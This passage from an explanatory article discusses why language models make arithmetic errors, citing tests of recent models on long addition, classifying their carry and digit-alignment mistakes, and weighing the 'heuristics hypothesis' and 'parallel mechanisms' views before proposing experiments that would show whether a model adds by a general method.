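Poor arithmetic can also result from the training method. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. But the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely at multiplication under standard training and reached 99 percent accuracy with the same architecture when it was also trained to predict running sums.

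### How accurate are newer models?

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits. They used 100 problems for each length and asked for just the answer. Without a code tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of problems wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum.

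Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. In a close-carry error, it carries when a column adds to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds to 10. Together, they accounted for 92.4 percent of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 percent by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9 percent by GPT-5. Misalignment seems to depend on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 splits numbers into three-digit tokens, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

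The close-carry errors looked like independent accidents. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)^n

About 19 percent of the columns in a random sum are borderline. If p is 1 percent, a model that makes no other errors would get about 96 percent of 20-digit sums right and 83 percent of 100-digit sums. A person who used the school method and occasionally slipped would show the same kind of decline. Falling accuracy on longer numbers is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a general method.

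Stronger models have since replaced all of these. In an informal check updated in June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered each of seven multiplication problems correctly five times, including one with two nine-digit numbers. Multiplication is harder than addition, so these models can presumably add numbers of that length too, but seven problems are too few to reveal rare errors. Many recent models can work through a problem in hidden text before replying, so neither test establishes how accurate they are without written steps. The clearest figures for that are still for small models and small numbers, such as Llama3.1-8B's 98 percent on sums of two numbers below 100.

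### Can heuristics add up to a general method?

Some interpretability researchers go further than Nikankin and colleagues. Their "heuristics hypothesis" is that neural networks contain only simple rules, and that enough of these in combination can produce general abilities. School arithmetic supports the second claim. A child who has memorised the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying can add numbers of any length by applying the same rules to each column in turn.

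An obvious objection is that the hypothesis can't be wrong, because any computation breaks down into simple steps. Each logic gate in a computer follows a trivial rule, but a list of the gates wouldn't explain the software. Supporters answer that people will be able to understand the heuristics in a network, which could at least turn out to be false. A critic has suggested making this claim stricter, for example by requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others.

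Tests of GPT-4 on simple ciphers show that calling a method a "heuristic" tells us little about what the model can do. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was unusually good at shifts of 13, by far the most common kind in ordinary text, which suggests a specialised rule. But when it could write out its reasoning, it also did better on small shifts than on large ones, as if it were moving letters one place at a time and sometimes making mistakes. One side called this noisy reasoning. The other called it a heuristic for moving a letter one place, which the model could repeat only a limited number of times. Both descriptions fit the results, so it is more useful to ask how many times the model can repeat the step.

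Beckmann and Queloz think language models normally combine several methods on one problem, which they call "parallel mechanisms". A transformer has thousands of parts that can each contribute to an answer, so training puts little pressure on the model to develop one elegant rule when many crude ones will do. They think this makes machine understanding very different from human understanding, since philosophers have long held that the deepest understanding relies on few principles. This is a reason to call the mixture inelegant, and having more rules makes a method harder to check, but a method with a thousand rules could still be right every time.

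Beckmann and Queloz also point out that one of the parallel mechanisms may be a sound general method that the others outweigh. In logic problems, researchers found that circuits responding to the plausibility of an argument's content outweighed a circuit that correctly followed its form. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has no general method. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model or remove the interference.

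### A test for generality

A large model has probably seen most of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in training. But there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model that adds random ones correctly can't be recalling the answers. The results of Bie and colleagues already rule out pure memorisation for this reason. However, random sums rarely contain the long chains of carries that distinguish a general method from one that uses only nearby digits.

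Researchers could instead use pairs of sums that differ only in the last digit of one number. For example, 555,555 + 444,444 is 999,999, while 555,555 + 444,446 is 1,000,001, so changing that digit changes the first digit of the answer. Once the chain of carries was longer than its lookahead, a model with a fixed lookahead would have to guess the first digit and would get about half of these problems right, however well it did on random sums. A model with a noisy estimate of the carry would approach the same accuracy more gradually. If accuracy fell no faster than occasional errors in each column would explain, even on chains much longer than any in training, the mixture would be general in the sense that matters for addition.

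In small networks, researchers could also control the training data. They could leave out every sum that adds a 7 to an 8 in the third column, keep sums that do so only in other columns, and then test the network on the omitted sums. A network that uses the same rules for every column should get them right, while one with separate rules for each column would have no basis for an answer.
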